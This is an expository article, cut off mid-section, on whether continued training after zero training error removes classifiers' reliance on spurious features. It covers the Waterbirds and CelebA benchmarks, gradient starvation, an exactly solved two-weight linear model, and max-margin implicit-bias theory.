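# Loss saturation after zero training error and the persistence of spurious-feature weights

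## The freezing argument and the two datasets used to test it

Neural networks readily learn spurious correlations, in which a property of the input accompanies the label in most of the training data but does not determine it. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a network can come to rely on the grass, and it will then do badly on a cow in a desert. Training often continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, and it is not obvious how the extra training affects this reliance. One common argument is that it has no effect, because the loss is by then too close to zero to change any weight.

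The usual test bed is Waterbirds, an image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. The bird determines the label, so it is the *core feature*. The background is the *spurious feature*. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over an ocean or a lake, and 95% of landbirds appear in front of a forest.

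Two labels and two backgrounds make four *groups*. The background matches the label in the two *majority groups* but not in the two *minority groups* (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water). The *majority share* p is the fraction of training examples in the majority groups, here 0.95. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training set. Average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on a small group is low, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest test accuracy of any group.

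A network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do poorly on one group of test images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds for 300 epochs (passes through the training set). It classified every training image in all four groups correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the same kind of network correctly classified at least 99.9% of every training group but only 41.1% of the worst test group.

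As a simplification, suppose the network's score is the sum of a core-feature contribution and a spurious-feature contribution. The *spurious weight* is the size of the spurious contribution, and the *relative spurious weight* is that size divided by the size of the core contribution. On a new image of a waterbird in a forest, the two contributions have opposite signs, and the network classifies the bird correctly only if the relative spurious weight is below 1. The network can classify a training image correctly even when the relative spurious weight is above 1, provided it has also memorized something peculiar to that image.

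### Zero training error and zero loss

For two classes, the *margin* m of an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the other. The example is correct when m is positive. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, then takes the form of the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m has magnitude 1/(1 + exp(m)). An example's gradient on any weight is this factor times the weight's effect on the margin, so the factor controls how much the example can still change the weight.

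| Margin m | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

An example is classified correctly as soon as its margin m exceeds zero, when its gradient factor is still about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. *Zero training error*, the point from which every training example is correct, therefore comes long before zero loss. *Loss saturation* is the later state in which margins are so large that loss and gradient are both close to zero. The gradient factor shrinks about 11,000-fold between m = 0 and m = 10 but never reaches zero at any finite margin, so the dispute is about whether the remaining gradient is enough to matter within a training run of realistic length.

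### The argument in four premises

Only some examples supply a gradient that would shrink the spurious weight. For a waterbird over water, a larger spurious weight means a larger margin, so majority examples push the weight up. Minority examples push it down. Removal needs minority examples that still push, and push harder in total than the majority does. The freezing argument gives a reason why they stop:

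1. The network learns the spurious feature first, because it is easy to learn and fits most of the training examples.
2. The core feature then fits the remaining examples, those in the minority groups.
3. With every example on the correct side, the margins keep growing until all the losses saturate.
4. No gradient remains to remove the spurious weight.

The conclusion is *freezing*: saturation leaves the learned spurious weight where it is.

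Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, come closest to stating the full argument. They study linear classifiers with a spurious feature that takes the values +B and −B and agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples. At the start of training all examples have roughly the same loss, so the first updates average over them, and the spurious weight moves in proportion to pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B. This is zero at p = 0.5 and 0.9B at the Waterbirds value of 0.95, close to the B it would be if the background always matched the label. Later gradients may undo this early movement, but they shrink as the losses fall, so the correction takes exponentially long. This claim is weaker than literal freezing. In the simplest case they analyze, unlimited training would remove the reliance on the spurious feature, since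 gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution (the separating classifier whose smallest margin is largest for a given weight norm). A run that stops after 300 epochs may be too short to distinguish such a slow correction from no correction.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) casts doubt on the first two premises. Qiu, Kuang and Goel built artificial datasets in which they could set the difficulty of the core and spurious features separately. For one family of features, in which learning the simple parts helps with the harder ones, networks learned the core and spurious features at the same time, rather than the spurious one first. The freezing argument can still hold, because it requires only that the spurious weight be substantial when the losses saturate, regardless of the order in which the network learned the features.

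Memorization is a harder problem because the minority examples can saturate without much help from the core feature. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples with p = 0.9, giving extra weight to the minority groups. The small models could not fit all the examples, and the best of them had a worst-group test error of 28.5%. For models large enough to reach zero training error, this error levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with uninformative noise, the large models no longer did worse than the small ones. They suggest that large models use the spurious feature for the majority and memorize the minority. If that also happens with real images, premise 2 is partly false, and poor worst-group accuracy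 late in training may come as much from the network never properly learning the core feature as from its failing to drop the spurious one.

### Gradient starvation, and the narrower claim at issue

Much of the intuition behind premise 4 comes from work on *gradient starvation*. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They consider a class in which every example contains one feature and only some examples also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are perfectly informative. The second feature's weight grows at a rate that contains the factor 1/(1 + exp(m)). The first feature has already made m large, which makes this factor small, so the second feature is learned slowly.

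By their theorem, if a tenth of the class contains the second feature and training stops once the network assigns at least 99.99% probability to the correct label on every example of the class, its confidence on a new example that contains only the second feature is at most 72%. They also ran a test with photographs of cats and dogs, making every dog picture brighter and every cat picture darker. The network scored 100% on altered test pictures and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

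Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) later formally defined the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to j. In symbols, dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0, where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the response to feature j at the training optimum. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a linearized network under cross-entropy. In a small two-dimensional experiment, they shifted the data slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network then used the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one, even with longer training.

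These results support the claim that saturation slows the learning of the core feature. Freezing is a different claim, that saturation prevents the removal of the spurious feature, and the starvation results provide little evidence about it. In the theorem of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, no example contradicts the first feature, so no gradient ever pushes its weight down, whether or not the loss has saturated. Similarly, the cats and dogs training set contained no dark dogs, so no example penalized the use of brightness at any stage of training.

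Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network can fit the book by learning the arrows. They say explicitly that the harm lies in failing to learn chess, and they consider learning the arrows harmless in itself. Their remedy, a penalty on large outputs called spectral decoupling, therefore aims to let the network learn the missing features. The freezing argument is meant to settle a separate question, which is whether a network that has learned both the arrows and chess will later stop relying on the arrows.

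### What Waterbirds and CelebA contain

Testing that claim requires a dataset with minority examples, since only their gradient could remove the spurious weight. Both of the usual datasets have some, but not many. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. The counts below come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024).

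| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
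| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Waterbirds fits the freezing argument well. A rule based only on the background would correctly classify 95% of its 4,795 training images, so premise 1 is easy to believe. The other 240 images are exceptions, and only 56 of them show waterbirds on land. A ResNet-50 has more than 20 million parameters and can easily memorize 56 images.

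CelebA is imbalanced in a different way. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that 24.2% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men. "Not blond" is therefore the better guess for both genders, and labeling every woman blond and every man non-blond would be correct for only 55% of the training images. The non-blond class is nearly balanced by gender, but women outnumber men by more than 16 to one in the blond class. Dividing CelebA into majority and minority groups is therefore useful only within the blond class, where blond men are the group to watch. The test set has only 180 blond men, so each one changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and small fluctuations late in training mean little.

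Waterbirds also contains errors. In *MaskTune*, Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds labeled "waterbird" and background photographs that already contained other birds. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) shows some of the label errors, with the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee classed as water species. All three names contain the letters "tern", and terns are on the list of seabirds that defines the waterbird class, so a careless text match is a likely cause.

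The effect of these errors on accuracy is hard to determine. After corrections, Taghanaki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ERM and compared it with the 60% from the original 2019 paper. But the two figures come from different training runs, and Idrissi and colleagues had already reached 85.5% with ERM before the corrected version came out, by tuning the training settings and picking the best epoch on validation data. The label errors therefore probably explain only part of the 20-point difference. LaBonte and colleagues use the uncorrected images, as is standard, and Waterbirds is still used as a benchmark, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). Given the differences between training runs, the direction of a curve within one run is more trustworthy than a comparison of absolute accuracies from different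 papers.

### Standstill, recovery and decline

After training error reaches zero, worst-group accuracy can rise, fall or stay flat as training continues.

The freezing argument predicts that the relative spurious weight stays at the value it had when the loss saturated. Flat test accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because accuracy changes only when a test example crosses the decision boundary, and the weights can drift considerably without any example crossing.

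In a *recovery*, worst-group test accuracy rises while training accuracy stays at 100%. The relative spurious weight has fallen, either because the spurious weight shrank or because the core feature's contribution grew past it. In the second case, the freezing argument would be right about the spurious weight but wrong about how the classifier behaves. In the 2019 Waterbirds runs, worst-group test accuracy rose from 6.7% after one epoch to 60.0% after 300, but accuracy on the worst training group was only 7.1% after one epoch. Much of the rise may therefore come from the network fitting the minority examples for the first time, which doesn't count as recovery.

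*Decline* means a falling curve. LaBonte and colleagues observed one on CelebA when they sampled blond faces more often to give the two classes equal weight, and they attribute it to overfitting on the few blond men. A falling curve shows that the network has not stopped changing, but the spurious weight need not have grown, because memorizing the minority examples in ever finer detail could produce the same curve.

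## What vanishing gradients do to a spurious weight in a linear classifier

The freezing argument is easiest to check in a linear classifier with one weight for the core feature and one for the spurious feature, because its training equations can be solved exactly. Nagarajan and colleagues use this model to show that gradient descent picks up a spurious feature even when the core feature alone would be enough.

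### The four-point example

The label is +1 or −1, and the core input equals the label. The spurious input equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise, so the data occupy only four distinct points. The classifier computes

score = a × (core input) + b × (spurious input)

and predicts +1 when the score is positive. Here a is the core weight, b is the spurious weight, and b/a is the relative spurious weight. The margin (the score times the label) is a + b for every majority example and a − b for every minority example.

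Two simplifications make the model solvable. The exponential loss exp(−m) replaces the logistic loss, which it closely matches once the margin m is large. Training also runs in continuous time, the limit of very small steps, so the time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Both weights start at zero. The average loss is

L = p exp(−(a + b)) + (1 − p) exp(−(a − b))

and gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

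da/dt = p exp(−(a + b)) + (1 − p) exp(−(a − b))

db/dt = p exp(−(a + b)) − (1 − p) exp(−(a − b))

In both lines, the first term comes from the majority and the second from the minority. Both groups push a up, but they push b in opposite directions.

Both rates contain the factor exp(−a), which shrinks toward zero as a grows. This is the vanishing gradient of the freezing argument. Dividing the second rate by the first cancels it:

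db/da = [p exp(−b) − (1 − p) exp(b)] / [p exp(−b) + (1 − p) exp(b)] = tanh(b* − b)

where b* = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The function tanh has the same sign as its argument and is zero at zero. So b rises when it is below b*, falls when it is above, and settles at b*. For p = 0.95, b* is ½ ln 19, or about 1.47. It is zero only when p = 0.5, so with any spurious correlation at all b never returns to zero.

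When b = b* and p = 0.95, the margin of a minority example is 2b* ≈ 2.94 smaller than that of a majority example, so its gradient is 19 times as large. There are also 19 times as many majority examples, so the two groups' effects on b cancel exactly, and b settles there. They would still cancel if every gradient were a thousand times larger, so saturation doesn't determine where b settles. It does control how fast a grows, and therefore how quickly the classifier moves along its path.

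### How slowly the relative weight falls

The sum and the difference of the two weights each follow an equation of their own, and solving these gives

a + b = ln(1 + 2pt)

a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The minority margin a − b is positive at every t > 0, so this classifier has zero training error as soon as training starts, and all changes in b happen after that. For p = 0.95, the weights change as follows.

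| Time t | Core weight a | Spurious weight b | b/a | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 | 0.0095 |
| 800 | 5.86 | 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.0012 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 | 0.000001 |

By t = 100 the spurious weight b is within about 3% of its final value, although the minority examples still have a margin of only 2.4 and a usable gradient. After that, b hardly moves, and the relative weight falls only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly like ln t. The relative weight reaches 0.25 at about t = 800 but doesn't reach 0.1 until about t = 5.7 million. With a learning rate of 0.1, these times are 8,000 and 57 million steps.

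The time b/a takes to fall to a value r depends heavily on the majority share. The core weight a must reach b*/r, and because a grows only logarithmically, this time is exponential in b*/r.

| Majority share p | b* | Time until b/a = 0.25 | Time until b/a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 6 | 270 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 120 | 98,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 800 | 5.7 million |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 49,000 | 48 billion |

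A practitioner would hardly notice the problem at p = 0.75 and would never see the end of it at p = 0.99.

Nagarajan and colleagues ran the four-point task with the logistic loss, 2,048 examples, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.001. They plotted the spurious weight divided by the length of the weight vector, and this ratio seemed to level off at a higher value for larger p. The exact solution explains the apparent plateau. With those settings, one epoch advances t by only 0.064, so at p = 0.95 even the fall to b/a = 0.25 would take about 12,500 epochs. The choice of loss matters little here, since under the logistic loss b overshoots slightly, to about 1.52 near t = 100, and then drifts back toward the same 1.47.

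In this example, the spurious weight b starts at zero and only increases under the exponential loss, so the correction by later gradients that Nagarajan and colleagues describe does not occur. The classifier eventually ignores the background because the core weight outgrows b.

### Starting from a saturated classifier

The freezing argument is about a classifier that already relies too much on the spurious feature when its loss saturates. Training from zero at p = 0.95 never produces such a classifier, because b stops at 1.47. But a classifier might have a = 10 and b = 5, perhaps because an earlier round of training used data in which the background almost always matched the label. Majority examples then have a margin of 15 and minority examples a margin of 5. The average loss is about 0.0003, which most people would call saturated.

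Some gradient remains, and nearly all of it comes from the minority. Each minority example has a gradient factor of exp(−5), or 0.0067, against 0.0000003 for a majority example. Although majority examples outnumber minority examples 19 to 1, the total downward push on b is still more than 1,000 times the upward push. The spurious weight therefore falls, which agrees with the equation for db/da, because its current value of 5 is above b*.

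The spurious weight b falls slowly, though. It takes about 9,500 time units to go from 5 to 4, another 74,000 to reach 3, and another 830,000 to reach 2. The gradient from a minority example raises a as fast as it lowers b, so each unit that b loses adds about two units to the minority margin and cuts the minority gradient by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. The later steps take even longer than this factor suggests, because the majority gradient, which raises b, is no longer negligible as b approaches b*. After about 916,000 units, b is 2.0 and a is 13.4, so the relative weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.15.

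Balancing the groups changes b*, the value b approaches, more than it changes how fast b gets there. If the minority examples receive as much total weight as the majority, p is effectively 0.5 and b* is zero. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend oversampling the minority for this reason. In the saturated classifier above, b then falls from 5 to 4 in about 950 units instead of 9,500, because the minority counts ten times as much. But b still needs about 510,000 units to get down to 1. In slides on the same work, Nagarajan lists upsampling the minority as a remedy for this kind of reliance on the spurious feature, but notes that it overfits and has "poor dynamics".

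In this model, "frozen" means that b approaches a nonzero value very slowly. A run of ordinary length that begins with b = 5 could easily end with b = 4.9, which would look to an observer as if b had stopped changing. The distinction matters because a larger learning rate or a larger weight on the minority would speed up a correction that is already under way.

### When a spurious weight really does stop

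Even in linear models, gradient descent may never correct a spurious weight. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes logistic regression problems in which a leftover spurious weight stays at a nonzero value permanently, although nothing in the data supports it.

The outcome depends on the *support vectors*, the training examples with the smallest margin under the max-margin solution. In one dataset, 80 examples have a core input of 1 and no spurious feature. Another 80 have a core input of 4 and a spurious feature whose sign agrees with the label in half of them. The first 80 are the support vectors. They determine how fast the core weight grows, roughly as ln t, and their gradients shrink like 1/t. The other 80 have margins that grow about four times as fast, so their gradients shrink like 1/t⁴.

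Only those fast-saturating examples can correct the spurious weight. Their gradients shrink like 1/t⁴, which has a finite sum over all future steps, so the remaining correction can be too small to bring the weight to zero. The control dataset adds 80 examples that have a core input of 1 and also carry the spurious feature. The gradients of these added examples shrink like 1/t, whose sum grows without limit, and the spurious weight decays to zero.

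Tarmoun and colleagues trained both versions for 20,000 steps at ten learning rates between 0.01 and 10. The classifier without the extra examples kept a larger spurious weight, and the gap widened at the largest learning rates, where oscillations early in training had amplified the weight. On other datasets of the same type, larger learning rates reduced the remaining spurious weight instead.

They compare the spurious direction to a background texture that goes with the label during training. The comparison is loose because the feature in their data agrees with the label only half the time, so the leftover weight comes from the starting value of 0.15 and the oscillations, not from any correlation. Their example is still a useful contrast with the four-point example, where gradients on b shrink like 1/t and b reaches b* from any starting point. When b really freezes, its final value depends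 on its value when the relevant examples saturated. Freezing requires the examples that could correct the spurious weight to be unusually easy to classify from the core feature. Whether Waterbirds has this property is an open question, but photographs of waterbirds on land would have to show the bird more clearly than the typical photograph does.

Even then, the core weight continues to grow, so b/a still tends to zero.

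### A bound for a wider class of tasks

The four-point example is a special case of Theorem 2 in the paper by Nagarajan and colleagues. The theorem allows the core input to have many dimensions, as long as the task is what they call "easy to learn":

- The core feature determines the label perfectly, and its distribution is the same in training and testing.
- Within each class, the spurious feature is independent of the core feature.
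- The spurious feature takes only the values +B and −B in training, and it has an input coordinate of its own.

The theorem also requires the core inputs to have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups. Their Theorem 1 shows that without this condition, even the max-margin solution can rely on the spurious feature. They call this separate problem *geometric skew*, and they call the slow decay that remains when the condition holds *statistical skew*.

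Let R(t) be the spurious contribution to the score of a training example divided by the core contribution. Training starts from zero and minimizes the exponential loss in continuous time. For large t, and up to constant factors,

ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M ln(t + 1)) ≤ R(t) ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(t + 1)

M is the largest margin of any training example under the max-margin solution, scaled so that the smallest margin is 1, and c = 2(2M − 1)/B². The upper bound follows as in the four-point case, because b can never cross its balance point from below, while the core contribution grows like ln t. The lower bound holds because b moves a definite distance away from zero before the gradients fade.

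Researchers already knew that gradient descent can approach the max-margin direction as slowly as 1/ln t, and the theorem adds the dependence on p. Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and rise with p, so a stronger correlation means a larger relative weight at any time. In their slides, Nagarajan and colleagues summarize the bounds as "level of spurious correlation" divided by log t.

However, the bounds are far apart. With M = 1, B = 1 and p = 0.95, the numerator is 0.29 in the lower bound and 2.94 in the upper bound. As p approaches 1, the upper numerator grows without limit, while the lower one approaches 0.41. The theorem therefore establishes the 1/ln t rate, but it doesn't determine how steeply the relative weight depends on p in tasks more complicated than the four-point one.

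Nagarajan and colleagues found the same slowness on real data when they trained a linear classifier to predict obesity from features such as height, habits and means of transport. They used 500 examples in which taking public transport was correlated with the label. They created the correlation by duplicating majority examples, with p = 0.75 in one dataset and 0.85 in the other, and trained for up to 10,000 epochs, far past the point of zero training error. The spurious weight, relative to the length of the weight vector, approached its final value near zero slowly, and more slowly at p = 0.85. At their learning rate of 0.01 and batch size of 32, 10,000 epochs amount to only about 1,600 units of t.

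### The duplication experiment

Neural networks may rely on a spurious feature for many reasons, so this reliance is weak evidence that statistical skew is the cause. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect of skew by changing how often examples appear in the training set, without changing which examples it contains.

They began with images that had no spurious feature, made two copies of each, and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. These copies formed a control dataset with no spurious correlation. For the skewed dataset, they duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones by 10 to 1, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.91. Duplicates add no new points, so both datasets have the same max-margin solution and would be equivalent for a linear classifier with unlimited training time.

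The first test used Binary-MNIST, where the task is to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The spurious feature was an extra image channel whose pixels were either all off or all set to one constant value. The control dataset had 60,000 images, made from 30,000 originals, and the skewed one had 330,000. A fully connected network was trained on each dataset for 50 epochs.

The second test used a 20-layer ResNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The spurious feature was a set of colored lines with ten configurations, one for each class. The control dataset contained each of 5,000 photographs with all ten configurations. The skewed dataset added enough copies with the matching configuration to restore the 10-to-1 ratio, for a total of 455,000 images.

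On both tasks, the network trained on the skewed dataset lost more accuracy than the control when the researchers changed the strength of the spurious feature or its relation to the label at test time. The two datasets contained the same unique images, so the difference has to come from how often each image appeared. Fifty epochs on the larger MNIST dataset contain 5.5 times as many examples as on the control, but this extra training is unlikely to explain the difference, because in the linear theory more training reduces the relative spurious weight.

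The experiment supports the claim that frequency alone makes networks rely more on a spurious feature after a realistic amount of training. It doesn't show that saturation preserves this reliance, because the researchers compared networks at the end of training rather than following the spurious contribution over time. The CIFAR-10 control network was also somewhat sensitive to the colored lines, even though they carried no information about the class in its training data. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity has causes specific to neural networks. Qiu and colleagues also observed spurious features persisting in nonlinear networks that had learned the core feature. The two-weight equations don't cover models whose features change during training.

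Later work found other gaps between these skews and how real classifiers behave. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset without any spurious correlation they could think of between interpretable factors, and their classifiers still did worse on shifted data than on data like the training set. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, a follow-up by Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), reports that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations in them. So a value of b* computed from the 95% majority share of Waterbirds is at best a rough guide to how strongly a network will use the background.

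### How accuracy can rise while the spurious weight stands still

In the four-point example as described so far, test accuracy carries no information about b. The classifier labels a minority example correctly whenever b/a is below 1, which holds from the start, so accuracy is 100% in both groups throughout training.

Real test images vary more. Some birds are small, blurred or partly hidden, and a network extracts a weaker core signal from them. To imitate this, keep the training data as before but add Gaussian noise to the core input at test time, so that the core input multiplied by the label has mean 1 and standard deviation σ. A minority example is then correct when this product exceeds b/a, and

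minority accuracy = Φ((1 − b/a)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Only the ratio of the weights appears in the formula. Doubling both a and b makes the classifier more confident without changing a single prediction.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, minority accuracy rises from 77.4% at t = 10 to 89.5% at t = 100, 93.3% at t = 800, 95.0% at t = 10,000 and 96.2% at t = 1 million. Its limit is 97.7%. Between t = 800 and t = 1 million, the spurious weight rises by about 0.006, so the whole gain of nearly three percentage points comes from the growth of the core weight. Majority accuracy falls from 99.4% at t = 800 toward the same 97.7% limit, because the background improves majority accuracy less and less.

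The result depends on the core input being free of noise in training. Sagawa and colleagues studied synthetic data in which the core input is also noisy in training. The two classes then overlap, so with unlimited data no linear classifier can fit every example, and the weights stop growing at finite values. When the groups also receive equal total weight in the loss, the best linear classifier has a core weight of 2/σ² (8 for σ = 0.5) and a spurious weight of zero.

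The distribution of the core input affects the shape of the accuracy curve. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, used a version of the same task to study how accuracy changes with the strength of the spurious correlation at test time. Their core input is uniformly distributed between a minimum γ and a maximum c instead of taking a single value. If test inputs follow this distribution with γ = 0.1 and c = 1, minority accuracy is 83% when b/a = 0.25 and reaches 100% when b/a = 0.1. The curve is flat from then on, although the relative weight is still falling and the spurious weight is still 1.47.

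Researchers have to measure the spurious contribution itself to tell whether a recovery comes from a shrinking spurious weight or a growing core weight. In the two-weight model, switching an example's spurious input while holding its core input fixed changes the score by exactly 2b, however large a has become. The closest equivalent for Waterbirds is to paste the same bird onto a land background and a water background, and track the difference between the two scores alongside accuracy during training.

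## Where unlimited training leads: the max-margin solution

In the four-point example, enough training makes the background irrelevant because the max-margin solution gives it no weight. This depends on every bird in the example being equally easy to recognize. When some birds are harder to recognize than others, the max-margin solution can use the background, and then even unlimited training would not remove the model's reliance on it.

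### The direction gradient descent approaches

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss on data that some linear classifier can fit perfectly. They proved that for any starting point and any small enough learning rate, the weight vector after t steps is

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the smallest-norm vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The first term grows without limit, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ, which is the max-margin direction. (The leftover weight that Tarmoun and colleagues found belongs to ρ(t), which is why it can persist without affecting the final direction.)

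Unlimited training leads to the max-margin solution because gradients fade unevenly, as they did in the datasets of Tarmoun and colleagues. Examples with larger margins saturate sooner, so late updates come almost entirely from the support vectors. The weight vector therefore becomes a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the smallest-norm separator.

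The direction of the weights typically converges at the slow 1/ln t rate described earlier, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. From epoch 400 to the end, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, but the validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. The validation loss meanwhile rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights make the network assign higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers. A rising validation loss is therefore poor evidence that accuracy is falling.

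Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms have this property. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee zero training error, a smoothed version of the smallest margin, divided by the parameter norm to the power L, never decreases. On MNIST, this normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. It reached about 0.0012 when Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, so small gradients do cause much of the slowness.

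The solution that unlimited training reaches is less certain for networks than for linear models. Lyu and Li prove that the limiting direction satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximizing the margin, but in a deep network a direction that satisfies them need not have the largest possible margin. Two networks could end at different solutions, and one that relies on the background might keep doing so even if a core-only solution had a larger margin. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for a broader class that includes networks with residual connections, the defining component of a ResNet.

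The solution that training approaches also depends on the regularizer and the optimizer. Soudry and colleagues note that a fixed penalty on the weight norm generally leads to a solution other than the max-margin one, and most Waterbirds runs use such a penalty (weight decay). On one of their small datasets, the Adam optimizer had not reached the usual max-margin direction after two million epochs. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) therefore defines the margin relative to a general norm. The results below all use the Euclidean norm, which corresponds to plain gradient descent.

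### Why the smallest-norm separator can use the background

Nagarajan and colleagues begin their explanation of geometric skew, the subject of their Theorem 1, with the core features alone. They fitted max-margin classifiers to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the required norm grew with the number of training examples. They don't prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult cases.

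It follows that the few minority examples need a smaller norm than the full training set. Let N_all be the smallest norm with which the core features alone give every example a margin of at least 1, and N_min the smallest norm that does this for the minority only. Let the spurious input be +1 or −1, with weight b as before. The argument then compares two ways of fitting the data:

1. Using only the core features costs a norm of N_all.
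2. A spurious weight of 1 gives every majority example a margin of 1 with no help from the core features. It also takes 1 away from every minority example, so the core part must supply a margin of 2 there, at a norm of 2N_min. The total norm is √(1 + 4N_min²), assuming that this core part puts no majority example on the wrong side.
3. If this total is below N_all, the core-only classifier cannot be the max-margin solution.
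4. A classifier with b between 0 and 1 still needs a core margin of at least 1 − b on every example, which costs at least (1 − b)N_all. The max-margin solution can't cost more than the alternative in step 2, so b ≥ 1 − √(1 + 4N_min²)/N_all.

The upper bound comes from the minority. The core part must give these examples a margin of 1 + b, at a norm of at least (1 + b)N_min, and the whole classifier cannot cost more than N_all. With k = N_min/N_all, Nagarajan and colleagues summarize the result as

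1 − 2√k ≤ b ≤ 1/k − 1

This lower bound is looser than the one in step 4, and both hold only when the minority is clearly easier to fit than the majority.

Suppose there is a single core input, and define a bird's clarity as the label times this input. The hardest majority bird has clarity 0.1, and every minority bird in the training set has clarity 1. Then N_all = 10 and N_min = 1, so k = 0.1. The summary bounds put b between 0.37 and 9, and step 4 raises the lower bound to 0.78. The exact max-margin solution has core weight a = 1.82 and spurious weight b = 0.82. Its norm is 1.99, compared with 10 for a solution that uses only the core input. Its relative spurious weight is 0.45, so it misclassifies any minority test bird with clarity below 0.45, although it fits the training data perfectly.

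As p approaches 1, the minority shrinks, k falls toward zero and the lower bound on b approaches 1. Reversing the background then changes a margin by about 2, which is enough to misclassify an example whose training margin was 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed the predicted trend with max-margin classifiers on MNIST digits. When they reversed the spurious feature in every test image, accuracy fell as p rose from 0.5 to 1.

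Giving the minority more weight in the loss lowers b*, but it does not change the max-margin solution, because the training points stay the same. Removing majority examples can change the solution, because it may remove the hard ones.

### Large models and memorized minorities

Theorem 1 assumes that the core features can separate the training set. A large network can also separate it by memorizing individual images. In a 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues examined how this memorization affects the minority groups. They gave each group equal total weight in the loss and varied the size of the model.

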